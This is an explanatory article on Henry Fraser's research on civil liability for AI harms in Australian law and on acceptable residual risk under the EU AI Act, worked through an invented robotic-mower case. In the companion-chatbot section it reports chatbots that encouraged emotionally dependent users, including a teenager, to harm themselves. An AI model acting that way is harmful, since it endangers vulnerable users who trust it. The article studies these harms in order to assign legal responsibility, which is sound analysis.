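# Henry Fraser on liability and accountability for AI in Australian law

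## Who is Henry Fraser, and what must a person harmed by AI prove in Australian law?

Henry Fraser is a lecturer in law at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. He studies civil liability for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning who should compensate a person harmed by an AI system and what that person should have to prove first. He completed a doctorate in law at Oxford in 2018 and, according to QUT's profile *Dr Henry Fraser*, has more than ten years' experience as a practising lawyer, mostly in technology, intellectual property and privacy. He also co-founded Treescribe, a contract automation startup. He held a postdoctoral post at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which studies the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. ADM+S's page *Henry Fraser* still lists him as an associate investigator.

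AI products sold in Australia are seldom the work of one company. One firm may gather the data, another train the model, a third build the model into a product and a fourth sell it. Fraser's papers all address how to "allocate, coordinate and enforce responsibility", as QUT puts it, across such chains. He wants developers and users of AI to know their legal risks, victims to have a workable path to compensation, and regulators to know where to step in.

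Fraser wrote most of this work with others. *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), with Snoswell and Simcock, deals with proof when nobody can readily tell why a system did what it did. *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), with Nicolas Suzor, offers a theory of fault for products with many makers. A paper with José-Miguel Bello y Villarino is about how much risk the European Union's AI Act lets a maker leave in place. Fraser has mostly written on policy in groups too. For example, he was one of fifteen contributing authors to the *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* by Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024).

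Fraser gave an early sign of his outlook in the December 2021 issue of *Australian Book Review*, where he reviewed *We, the Robots?*, legal scholar Simon Chesterman's study of how far existing law can cope with AI. In the review, *The people, not the robots*, he sided with Chesterman against "AI exceptionalism", the idea that ordinary law can't deal with machines that act on their own. He complained that the literature was full of "vague misgivings" about holding humans responsible for unforeseeable harms caused by autonomous robots. He preferred Chesterman's treatment of autonomy as a question of whether, how and with what safeguards people hand decisions to machines.

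Chesterman sorts automated decisions into types. For some, the law need only allocate risk, through negligence, product liability and insurance. A human must make certain public decisions for them to be legitimate, and in other cases shared morality requires a human to answer for what the machine decided. Fraser found this a little too neat. He asked whether AI's usefulness might outweigh qualms about legitimacy or morality where it decides better than people do. He also suggested a reply Chesterman might give, that red lines are still being drawn. The review is weak evidence of Fraser's own theory, because it is short and much of it describes Chesterman's. But Fraser's later papers deal almost entirely with allocating risk, where the starting point is what Australian law already requires a claimant to prove.

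### An invented case

Ruth buys a robotic lawnmower for $2,500 from a hardware chain. An Australian company sells the mower under its own brand. An overseas factory builds it, and a software firm in another country trained the vision model that tells grass from obstacles. The box is labelled "will stop for people and pets". One evening Ruth reaches into long grass for a dropped phone. The mower does not stop, and it cuts two of her fingers and destroys the phone. She now has medical bills, lost wages and a mower she no longer wants.

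### Negligence

Negligence is a civil wrong in which someone who owed a duty of care failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. Judges developed it, and in the early 2000s the Australian states wrote parts of it into statute. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, in *Negligence, elements of a claim, duty of care, standard of care*, traces New South Wales' *Civil Liability Act 2002* to worries about how courts were applying the law and about rising insurance premiums. Several parts of the Act favour defendants, reflecting those worries. The other states have similar Acts, so this one can serve as an example.

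Ruth must first show that the defendant owed her a **duty of care**. This is easy to show against the factory, since courts have accepted since the 1930s that manufacturers owe a duty to the people who use their goods. It is harder to show against the software firm. In *When machines malpractice*, which discusses AI in hospitals, the law firm Barry Nilsson treats a developer's direct duty to patients as a theoretical possibility and expects such claims to be made under consumer law instead.

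**Breach.** Under section 5B, a person is not negligent in failing to take a precaution unless three things hold:

- the risk was foreseeable, meaning that the person knew or ought to have known of it;
- the risk was "not insignificant";
- a reasonable person in that position would have taken the precaution.

Courts decide the last point by weighing factors such as the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. Ruth therefore has to name a precaution the maker should have taken, such as training the model on more pictures of hands half hidden in grass or fitting a sensor that stops the blade on contact.

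The makers will probably contest foreseeability. Everyone can foresee that a mower may cut a hand, so a defendant will describe the risk more narrowly, as the chance that this model would misread this image in this light. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* warns that the creators of an AI system may escape liability by arguing that they could not reasonably have foreseen the damage. In a 2025 opinion piece, *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser accepts that nobody foresees or controls the outputs of an AI system as a car maker controls an airbag. But he denies that this makes the harms unforeseeable, because people choose the situations in which such systems operate. He seems clearly right about the mower. Its designer can know that a camera that must tell fingers from grass will sometimes fail, without predicting any particular failure.

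Other sections of the New South Wales Act make Ruth's task harder. If the brand sends out a software update after the accident and the mowers then recognise hands, under section 5C the update is not by itself an admission of liability. Section 5I excludes liability for an "inherent risk", which is one that reasonable care and skill cannot avoid. A maker could argue that every trained model makes some errors and that one of them caused Ruth's injury. That argument is circular unless the maker also shows that reasonable care would not have reduced the errors or contained their effects, which is again the question of breach. Under section 5H, a defendant owes no general duty to warn of an obvious risk. Blades obviously cut, but it is open to argument whether the risk that a machine sold as stopping for people may fail to stop is also obvious.

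**Causation.** Section 5D requires that the negligence was a necessary condition of the harm (the harm would not have happened without it) and that it is appropriate for the defendant's liability to extend to that harm. Under section 5E, the claimant "always" bears the burden of proving causation on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

Causation is probably the weakest part of Ruth's case. She must show that a model with better training would have stopped the mower that evening. An expert testing this would want the model, the training data and the mower's records, all of which other companies hold. In an "exceptional case", the Act lets a court accept causation without proof that the negligence was a necessary condition, after considering whether and why the defendant should bear responsibility. The court must do so "in accordance with established principles", and it is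 an open question whether a case involving an unreadable model would qualify. Defendants may also argue, as the Monash Lens article anticipates, that the AI's unexpected act broke the chain of causation. That argument looks weak against a company that sold the mower to run unattended.

**Damage.** The Act covers personal injury, property damage and economic loss, and Ruth has suffered all three. A claim for purely mental harm requires a recognised psychiatric illness, so someone who was distressed by a chatbot but did not become ill would fail to prove damage.

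### Misleading conduct

The Australian Consumer Law is a schedule to the federal *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* and applies across the country. Section 18 prohibits businesses from conduct that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. A company can break this rule even if it acted honestly and reasonably, as the final report of the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) notes. The rule also applies when software produces the misleading content. The report cites the penalties that the competition regulator won in 2022 against Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose algorithm produced misleading results.

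Ruth can point to the promise on the box that the mower will stop for people. It did not stop, and she does not have to explain why. If a court reads "will stop" as a statement about the future, section 4 treats the company as having had no reasonable grounds for it unless someone brings evidence that it did. In practice, the company would have to produce its test results, which Ruth could not easily get in a negligence claim. She must still show that the promise caused her loss, for example by showing that she would not have bought the mower without it.

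However, section 137C of the same Act bars damages for death or personal injury in claims about misleading conduct, except those about tobacco. Ruth might recover the price of the mower and perhaps the phone, but not damages for the injury to her fingers.

### Consumer guarantees

Consumer guarantees are minimum standards that apply to a sale whether or not the seller promises them, and a contract cannot exclude them. Goods must be of acceptable quality, which includes being safe and free from defects, and must be fit for any purpose the buyer disclosed. The guarantees cover household goods at any price, and most other purchases under $100,000. Ruth's claim is against the hardware chain that sold her the mower. If the manufacturer was at fault, the chain can recover its costs from the manufacturer, so the buyer does not have to work out who made what.

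The Australian Treasury notes that a buyer seeking a refund need only show that a malfunction occurred, not what caused it. Because a mower that fails to stop for a hand is unsafe, it counts as a "major failure", and Ruth can choose between a refund and a replacement.

To be compensated for the injury, she must prove that the malfunction caused her loss. According to the discussion paper that opened the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), damages may also depend on whether the loss was reasonably foreseeable, and products that keep learning after sale could complicate that question. A claim for more than the price of the goods therefore raises some of the same difficulties as a negligence claim. Even simple claims can stall, and in a 2023 survey, 31% of consumers who had acted on a problem had not yet had it resolved.

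The guarantee also covers only the buyer or someone who received the goods as a gift. If the mower had cut a neighbour's child, the child would need another legal basis for a claim.

### Safety defects

Both the child and Ruth could use Part 3-5 of the Australian Consumer Law, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by unsafe goods. It is probably Ruth's best claim, and she does not have to prove carelessness. Under section 9 of the July 2025 text (Commonwealth of Australia, 2025), goods have a safety defect when they are less safe than the public can fairly expect. A court looks at how the manufacturer marketed the goods, what warnings came with them, what people might reasonably do with them and when the manufacturer supplied them. The slogan on the box again helps Ruth because it raises the level of safety that people may expect.

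It is also easier to find a defendant, because section 7 defines "manufacturer" to include any company that puts its own brand on the goods, as well as the importer if the actual maker has no place of business in Australia. Ruth can therefore sue the Australian brand instead of the overseas factory.

Ruth must still prove that the mower had a defect and that the defect caused her injury. The Australian Treasury gives a similar example of a voice-controlled vacuum cleaner that runs into furniture. It suggests that a consumer could show that the manufacturer knowingly trained the system on unrepresentative data, but concedes that this would be hard without access to the data. That is more than section 9 requires, since a consumer does not have to prove that the manufacturer knew anything. Ruth can argue from what the mower did and the claims on its box. But one failure may not be enough, because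 people may not be entitled to expect a machine that never errs. She would want evidence of how often these mowers fail to detect a hand, and the manufacturer has most of that evidence.

The manufacturer also has defences, which it must establish itself. Two of them fit AI awkwardly:

- *The defect did not exist when the manufacturer supplied the goods.* If an update in the month before the accident made the mower worse at seeing hands, the maker could say that it had sold a safe product. The Australian Treasury accepts that the defence assumes a maker who loses control of the goods at sale, and suggests that technical amendments may be necessary.
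- *The state of scientific or technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.* Some people who responded to the review feared that makers would plead the unpredictability of AI here. The Australian Treasury sees a high bar: the maker's own ignorance is not enough, because the defect must have been one that nobody could have found at the time. On that reading, opacity is of little help to a maker that skipped the tests which would have exposed the problem.

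As the maker of a component, the software firm has a separate defence if the defect is attributable only to the design of the finished mower or to the instructions sold with it.

All of this depends on the mower being "goods". Computer software counts as goods, and in a case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that this includes downloaded software. But many AI products are supplied as online services, or as a mixture of goods and services, and the Australian Treasury found the definition uncertain enough to suggest amending it. The distinction matters to an injured person because Part 3-5 does not cover services. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, its user can rely on guarantees that the service is fit for its purpose and that the supplier provides it with due care and skill. A user who cannot show that the service was unfit for its purpose must prove that somebody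 was careless.

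## How can a claimant prove fault when an AI system is opaque and many firms built it?

To show that somebody was careless, a claimant usually has to explain what went wrong, and Ruth may find that nobody can. Her mower's vision model is probably a deep neural network, with millions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Nobody wrote a rule about hands, so an engineer could read every number and still not know why the blade kept turning. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022) point out in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* that even developers can never be entirely sure how such a network arrived at a result.

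They treat the lack of an explanation as a harder problem than commercial secrecy, because a court cannot order a company to disclose an explanation that does not exist. If a company does not want to hand over its model or test results, courts have procedures for balancing commercial interests against a claimant's need for evidence.

*AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*, a research paper by the same three authors, proposes combining expert evidence, legal argument, court procedure and explainable AI (technical methods that describe how a model works or why it gave a particular output). According to Dela Cruz (2022), in *ACM FAccT 2022*, the paper stresses that explanations must suit the elements of a claim, meaning the facts the claimant has to prove. In practice, a lawyer decides which fact is missing and asks the court for access to whatever might prove it. An expert then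 chooses a method that bears on that fact and defends the results in court. Ruth may need to know how often these mowers fail to stop for a hand, but she does not need a full account of the model.

### The Trivago case

The paper starts from the competition regulator's case against Trivago, which had advertised that it would help people find the "best price" for a hotel room. The regulator argued that the ranking often depended on how much a booking site had offered to pay Trivago.

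Peter Leonard, a lawyer and consultant, describes the evidence in the Federal Court case against Trivago in SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020). Each side called a data scientist, and the two experts produced hundreds of pages of analysis and four different versions of the answers. But they agreed that in 66.8% of listings Trivago had given the top position to a more expensive offer over a cheaper one. Even Trivago's expert found that a booking site's bid was the second most important factor in choosing the top offer, with a relative importance of 33.8% to 44.8%. The court found against Trivago in January 2020 and imposed penalties of $44.7 million in April 2022.

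The judge relied mainly on the results of test queries, and the court did not have to examine the algorithm's inner workings. Leonard writes that both experts had confidential access to the algorithm, but Snoswell and colleagues say that the regulator's expert produced compelling evidence without full access to the system. The court set disclosure rules that protected Trivago's intellectual property.

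The case is encouraging, but it was fairly easy. A regulator brought it and could pay for experts, and Snoswell and colleagues concede that this kind of evidence will probably be expensive. The regulator also had to prove only that the site's general behaviour contradicted its advertising. It did not have to explain why a particular customer saw a particular ranking, which is closer to what Ruth must do in negligence.

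### Matching the evidence to the claim

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, to lawyers, cite the 2022 paper and go through what a court might want to know. To decide whether a product was defective, it may need the failure rate across all the units in use, and evidence on whether the maker trained the system for the setting in which it operated. It may also ask what the maker told users about when to step in. For Ruth, the match between evidence and claim would look roughly like this:

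| What Ruth must prove | Evidence that would help | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading conduct: the mower does not do what the box promises | Repeated tests with a dummy hand, much like the Trivago test queries | It does not explain her own accident, though this claim seldom requires that |
| Negligence: the maker left out a reasonable precaution | Training data, test results, risk assessments and complaints | The makers hold these records and may not have kept them |
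| Negligence: the precaution would have prevented the injury | The mower's logs, and reruns of the scene with altered images or a retrained model | A rerun shows what changes the output, which may not be what caused the failure |
| Safety defect: the mower is less safe than people can expect | Failure rates for all mowers sold, together with the warnings and advertising | No fixed failure rate marks the point at which errors become a defect |

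Explanations of a single output matter mostly for causation. Snoswell and colleagues give the example of a model that mistook a husky in a picture for a wolf. An explanation method marked the snow in the background as the part of the picture that had influenced the result. A similar explanation for Ruth's mower might show that the model had responded to the grass rather than the fingers. That would support an argument that the model needed more training pictures of half-hidden hands.

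Another method looks for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Buiten and colleagues warn that such techniques do not yet satisfactorily separate causation from correlation. Even if the mower would have stopped for a hand in a red glove, the missing glove may not explain the accident.

These methods suited the opaque systems of their time, which mostly sorted pictures or ranked offers, but they fit generative models less well. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation, the operating company's added instructions, the version of the model and usually chance, so the same question can produce a different reply a minute later. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is not much help. Buiten and colleagues note that when an opaque statistical system writes an explanation, the explanation's accuracy becomes a further concern.

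The approach that worked against Trivago remains more useful. An expert can run thousands of test conversations and count how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, as long as the same version is still available. If the company or the victim has kept the original conversation, the court can read exactly what the chatbot wrote.

Test results can also give limited help with causation. Suppose Ruth's model of mower misses a half-hidden hand 8 times in 100, and better training would cut that to 2. Assuming the retrained model makes no new mistakes, the training would prevent six of every eight injuries, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented hers. If it would only have cut the misses to 5, the chance falls to 37.5%, and Ruth would fail to prove causation on the balance of probabilities even if the maker had been careless. On figures like these, a precaution has to more than halve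 the failure rate before it helps her. Courts are also wary of deciding one accident on statistics alone, so she would want logs showing that the conditions that evening resembled the tests.

### Hazards instead of errors

A claimant may not have to explain why the AI system made an error. Snoswell and colleagues suggest this by analogy with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a woman who found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. In their account, the manufacturer was negligent because his bottling process was unsafe, and nobody expected him to predict or control what snails do. This overstates the decision, since the House of Lords ruled only that her claim could go ahead, and the parties settled before trial. The analogy is still useful, because a court can judge how well a developer tested, audited and monitored its system even if the developer could not foresee everything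 the system would do.

An Australian appeal, *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), soon took the idea further. A man developed a severe skin disease from chemicals left in woollen underwear. The Privy Council inferred negligence from the defect and did not require him to show which worker had been careless. An AI developer would reply that properly washed wool retains no chemicals, whereas a carefully trained model still makes mistakes. That distinction seems fair, and it means that a bad output alone will rarely prove that the developer's process was at fault.

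In *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), Fraser and Suzor look for fault beyond the model. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt for decades with accidents in partly automated systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter built on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, explains the core idea that safety depends on the whole system, including the people affected, the setting and the institutions around the technology, so nobody can ensure it through the design of the model alone.

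Fraser and Suzor apply this to the law of fault. They define an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions, rather than one wrong output with one technical cause. They identify three sources of risk: what the system lets people do, the context in which people use it, and how the organisations behind it arrange their work. On this view, the misread image was only the last step, and the hazard in Ruth's garden was an unattended blade that relied on an imperfect camera in long grass, with no back-up sensor and a slogan that encouraged people to trust it.

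This makes it easier to assign responsibility among several firms, because each controlled a different part of the arrangement. The software firm could foresee that a model trained on few pictures of hands would miss some hands. The factory knew there was no second sensor, and the Australian brand chose the slogan and presumably received the complaints.

### Companion chatbots

Fraser illustrates this for generative AI with companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. Several users became emotionally dependent on chatbots that encouraged them to harm themselves or others, and they acted on that encouragement. If the hazard is defined as the particular message that came before a death, a company can plausibly say that it could not have predicted that message.

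Fraser looks instead at how the companies set up and marketed their AI companions. In more than one instance, a provider marketed its companions directly to people with mental ill-health and made them available to children. Users could pick personas such as a "possessive girlfriend", or write their own with few restrictions. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute personality and feeling to very simple conversational programs and come to trust them. Fraser thinks a moment's reflection on these facts reveals the risks of dependency, manipulation, emotional abuse and incitement to self-harm.

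He concludes that providers' design choices and processes must be "rooted in empathy for fellow human beings". A judge would need specific precautions. Fraser's facts suggest several, and they fall to different firms:

- The company that runs the app could check ages, stop advertising to people in distress, withdraw the most abusive personas and direct a user who mentions suicide to human help.
- The developer of the underlying model may never see the app. It could still test how readily the model goes along with talk of self-harm, tell its business customers what it found, and restrict uses that it knows to be dangerous.
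- An app store could set a suitable age rating and act on complaints.

Fraser points to a lawsuit in the United States over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a teenager's suicide. The claimant sued the providers for negligence and defective product design, alleging failure to warn of risks, negligent marketing and negligent provision of mental health services, among other things. These allegations all concern people's decisions, which a court could examine without knowing how the model produced any sentence. But they show only how a lawyer can frame such a case. An Australian claimant would have to fit them to the local rules on duty, breach and causation, and Fraser claims only that there are "opportunities" for such suits in Australia.

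### How broadly may a claimant describe the risk?

Much of Fraser and Suzor's argument depends on whether a court accepts a defendant's narrow description of the risk, such as the one Ruth's mower maker would offer. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which is about autonomous agents and US law, Abungu (2026) expects defendants to describe risks in the same way. Abungu argues, much as Fraser does, that courts would misallocate responsibility if they let developers escape liability because the route from the system to the injury was novel, complex or obscure.

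Australian precedent also gives Fraser some support. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), a car killed a doctor who had stopped to help at the scene of an earlier crash. The High Court held that it was enough that the driver who caused the first crash could foresee harm of the same general character, even if he could not foresee the precise sequence of events.

But a description of the risk can also be too broad. If the risk is that lonely people may become attached to chatbots and come to harm, every provider foresaw it. Foreseeability then doesn't distinguish careful firms from careless ones, and the dispute shifts to which precautions were reasonable. A workable description probably has to mention the features that made this product dangerous, such as sexualised or violent personas that children could access.

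The companion chatbot is also a favourable example for Fraser because the danger seems obvious once someone points it out. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that those who could learn to foresee it currently have the least incentive to do so. Negligence also covers risks that a defendant ought to have known about, so a firm does not escape liability merely by avoiding testing. But the claimant must then show what proper testing would have revealed, which may require access to the untested model.

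The law is less settled for model developers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, is confident that existing common law doctrines should be sufficient. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of its paper, it expects courts to extend those doctrines step by step by analogy with earlier cases. The analogy with a manufacturer is good for a company that designs and sells a companion app. It is weaker for the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other firms build into thousands of products, because that developer may not know who the users are and may have no say over the personas or the advertising. Fraser and Suzor's approach suggests asking what the developer knew and controlled. If it knew that a customer was building companions for teenagers, a duty of care looks much more plausible than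 if it had only sold access to a model for general use.

### Causation remains

Even if the whole arrangement is a hazard, the claimant must still show that some precaution would probably have prevented the particular injury. Fraser and Suzor offer a wider choice of precautions, some of which are much easier to assess than a change to the model. For example, a court could assess whether an age check would have kept a 13-year-old off the service mostly from facts about the child and the check, without having to work out how different training would have changed a neural network and whether that would have altered one reply.

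Other precautions are harder to connect to the harm. A provider may argue that the user would have ignored a warning, was already seriously ill or would have found another chatbot. Claimants have more difficulty rebutting these arguments in New South Wales, where section 5D of the *Civil Liability Act* makes an injured person's later statement about what they would have done inadmissible unless it goes against their interest. The conversation with the chatbot may be better evidence, for example if it shows the user hesitating and the chatbot urging them on.

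When several firms are involved, the outcome can depend on how their precautions fit together. Suppose that either the model developer or the app company could have blocked a harmful reply, and neither did. Each failure was necessary for the harm, so both firms may be liable. In New South Wales, each would normally be liable to the injured person for the full amount, and the firms could then dispute their shares between themselves. Suppose instead that the app company ran no age check, and the app store did not pass on the child's age, which the check needed to work. The app company can say that a check would have achieved nothing, and the store can say the same about passing on the age. Thinking about the whole system helps to reveal this problem, but a claimant could still prove two careless acts and lose, unless a court treats the case as exceptional.

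### Better access to evidence, or less to prove

Both of Fraser's approaches need evidence that the defendants usually hold. A broad notion of hazard shifts attention from the model to complaints, test results, marketing plans and meeting minutes, but companies hold these too. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that even cases with merit often settle or are dismissed because the decisive facts are hidden in proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. They also examine inequalities in resources and expertise, which disclosure alone would not fix.

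Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) draws on 168 legal cases to make a related criticism of the emphasis on explanation. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot check the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2022 paper, because it pairs explainable AI with court procedure and expert evidence. But by the time a court orders disclosure, a company may have replaced the model or deleted the logs. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that regulators require AI companies to document their systems adequately. Of their proposals, this would probably help someone like Ruth the most. It would help more if companies also had to keep old versions of their models after a serious accident.

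Lawmakers could also reduce what a claimant has to prove. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive under which courts could, in some circumstances, presume the link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. The EU did adopt a new product liability directive in 2024, which lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A rule like that would help Ruth, because a maker that withheld its failure rates would risk losing on the question of defect.

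Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would go further. According to an abstract by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, reproduced on LexBlog, many tort scholars think AI's opacity will ordinarily make negligence or a defect infeasible to prove, so they want commercial distributors of AI to pay for the harm regardless. Geistfeld objects that the mainstream theory behind this conclusion biases the analysis in favour of strict liability. The Trivago case also gives some reason to doubt that proof is infeasible, at least where a claimant can test a system's general behaviour. In Australia, according to the Australian Catholic University's *Who's at fault when AI is in the dock?*, a book by the university's Juan Diaz-Granados suggests stronger liability rules where the benefits of AI are mostly private and profit-driven. That description fits most companion apps.

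Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to argue about what each firm should have foreseen. But firms would be less able to defend themselves by showing that they had taken care, and Fraser and Suzor want the law to examine that conduct. The claimant would also still have to prove causation, so the family of someone who died after months of conversations with a chatbot would have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death.

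## How much risk may the maker of a high-risk AI system leave in place?

When someone has been injured and sues for negligence, a court examines whether the company took enough care. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to examine this themselves before they sell their products. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts of that law while the EU institutions were still negotiating it, and asked how much precaution each would require.

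The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates most others lightly, and applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to education, jobs or essential services. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then decide whether the residual risk, which remains after precautions, is acceptable. Fraser (2023), in a short summary also called *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, gives the example of software that evaluates university applications across Europe. Its developer cannot rule out every unfair rejection, so it needs to know when it has reduced the risk enough.

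### "As far as possible"

The European Commission published its proposed AI Act in April 2021. Article 9 of that draft required each residual risk, and the overall residual risk, to be "judged acceptable". Providers had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, then control the remaining risks and inform users about them. They also had to take account of the "state of the art", including technical standards. The draft article did not mention cost.

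Fraser and Bello y Villarino call it unworkable to require developers to reduce risk without saying how much is enough. AI systems behave unpredictably, and a developer can always run one more test or add one more safeguard. The cost of compliance is therefore impossible to estimate, although the Commission had promised a burden in proportion to the risk.

They support this with the history of medical devices. EU device law also requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but now exempts reductions that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission left that exemption out of its AI draft, suggesting a stricter reading. It had already insisted on a strict reading for devices in 2010, when it objected to an international standard that let makers consider costs. The European version of the standard then ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices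 reported uncertainty about when makers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. It is mostly trade commentary and consultants' advice, and does not show what manufacturers did or whether patients got safer devices. Device makers also found a way to comply, because certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art precautions as evidence that a maker had done everything possible. Calling the requirement "unworkable" is therefore too strong. The better criticism is that the state of the art, which Fraser compares to a pressure valve, came to determine how much risk was acceptable.

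The Commission defined the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability", but did not make clear whether standards should follow it or determine it. In practice it seems to mean good industry practice, which large technology companies do much to shape. The paper cites a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in AI to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. The authors accept that Google may have been too cautious before. They object to it changing its practice for commercial reasons, because other companies may look to that practice to decide how careful the law expects them to be.

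### What reasonableness would add

The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks and called for "appropriate and targeted" precautions. Providers would weigh those precautions against the system's potential benefits, and the residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also moved towards reasonableness, but would have covered only the risks "most likely to occur". The authors thought this was perhaps too narrow, because it could have excluded rare disasters.

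They explain what "reasonably" would involve by drawing on negligence law, where courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of the precaution in money, time or convenience. Courts also consider how valuable the activity is to society and how much of that value the precaution would destroy.

The American judge Learned Hand put the first three into a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely have numbers for these, and mostly look for an obvious disproportion. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside the ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had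 not been negligent.

Speed limits illustrate the fourth factor. A limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars nearly useless. Guidance on medical devices gives the similar example of an electrosurgical unit, whose maker could reduce the risk by lowering the power until the unit no longer worked properly. By the same reasoning, if a system offers little benefit, its residual risk may be unacceptable even if the provider has managed it as well as anyone could.

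### A worked example

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and hospitals using it see a million such patients a year. Its mistakes lead to 40 serious injuries a year. When nurses ranked patients without it, mistakes led to 100 a year. The company is considering three further precautions, and it values preventing one serious injury at €500,000. All the figures are invented.

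| Precaution | Cost per year | Injuries prevented per year | Value of preventing them | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on more records of older patients | €1 million | 20 | €10 million | 0.1 |
| Add a second model that checks every ranking | €4 million | 4 | €2 million | 2 |
| Build a separate model for each hospital | €30 million | 1 | €0.5 million | 60 |

If "as far as possible" means regardless of cost, the company must take all three precautions. A simple cost-benefit comparison supports only the first.

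Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest a standard in between, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which comes from British safety law. Under it, a company may generally skip only those precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, but sixty times surely is, so the company would take the first two precautions and stop. The Commission had rejected this standard for medical devices.

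The third precaution could even cause injuries. With the first two in place, 16 people a year are still injured, and separate models would cut that to 15. But suppose the higher price leads hospitals that treat a fifth of the patients to go back to ranking without software. Those hospitals would then have 20 injuries a year and the others 12, for a total of 32.

### Why rights resist the arithmetic

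The example depends heavily on valuing a serious injury at €500,000. Someone who valued it at €20 million might well want the separate models too. But people can at least argue about such a figure, and safety regulators have long done so.

It is hard to know what to count when assessing the risks of the university admissions software. Suppose tests suggest that it wrongly rejects 30 qualified applicants with disabilities each year. The developer could estimate their lost earnings, but the discrimination would be wrong even if they all earned more elsewhere. Quicker decisions for 100,000 other applicants would not compensate those 30. The probability of harm is also uncertain, because rejected applicants seldom learn why. The developer may also need applicants' health data to test for this bias, which creates a risk to their privacy.

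StandICT.eu, a project that supports European work on technology standards, notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety but that they are lacking for other risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not claim that negligence law supplies the missing method. They describe judgements about risks to human rights as social and political as well as technical, so it matters a great deal who makes them.

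### Who should decide?

The authors want these judgements to have "civic legitimacy", by which they mean that people affected by AI should have a say, and that regulators with political authority should make the judgements or at least guide them. They doubt that technical standards bodies are suited to the task, because these consist largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money, eligibility or influence to take part, so the authors endorse proposals to fund these groups' participation and suggest that an EU AI Office work with them on detailed guidance.

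An obvious objection to this weighing is that it lets firms trade away other people's rights. A provider saves money on each precaution it leaves out, and it decides what to leave out before there is any victim or judge to contradict it. Even courts, which have constitutional authority to weigh such interests, face the criticism that judges use the "reasonable person" to disguise their own preferences. The "as far as possible" standard at least makes it clear that companies cannot use cost as an excuse.

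Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection. They reply that companies will consider costs under either rule, and that a reasonableness test makes the trade-off explicit. They would also require providers to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. Under ALARP, the greater the risk, the more disproportionate a precaution's cost must be before a provider can refuse it. Guidance from regulators and affected people would also limit the provider's discretion.

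The reply defends reasonableness well against the Commission's draft, which hid the same choices, but it is less convincing as a protection for rights. An open trade-off only helps if someone outside the company can see it. ALARP governs how much a company must spend to reduce risk, but it does not exempt any right from being traded off. Other law has to provide those exemptions, and discrimination does not become lawful because a provider judged the risk of it acceptable.

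### Article 9 as adopted

The negotiators took something from each draft. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, compares with the earlier versions as follows:

| | Commission's draft | Parliament's draft | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | "Reasonably foreseeable" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
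| Residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Benefits of the system | No mention | Providers weigh precautions against them | No mention |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | No mention | Involved "when relevant" | No mention |

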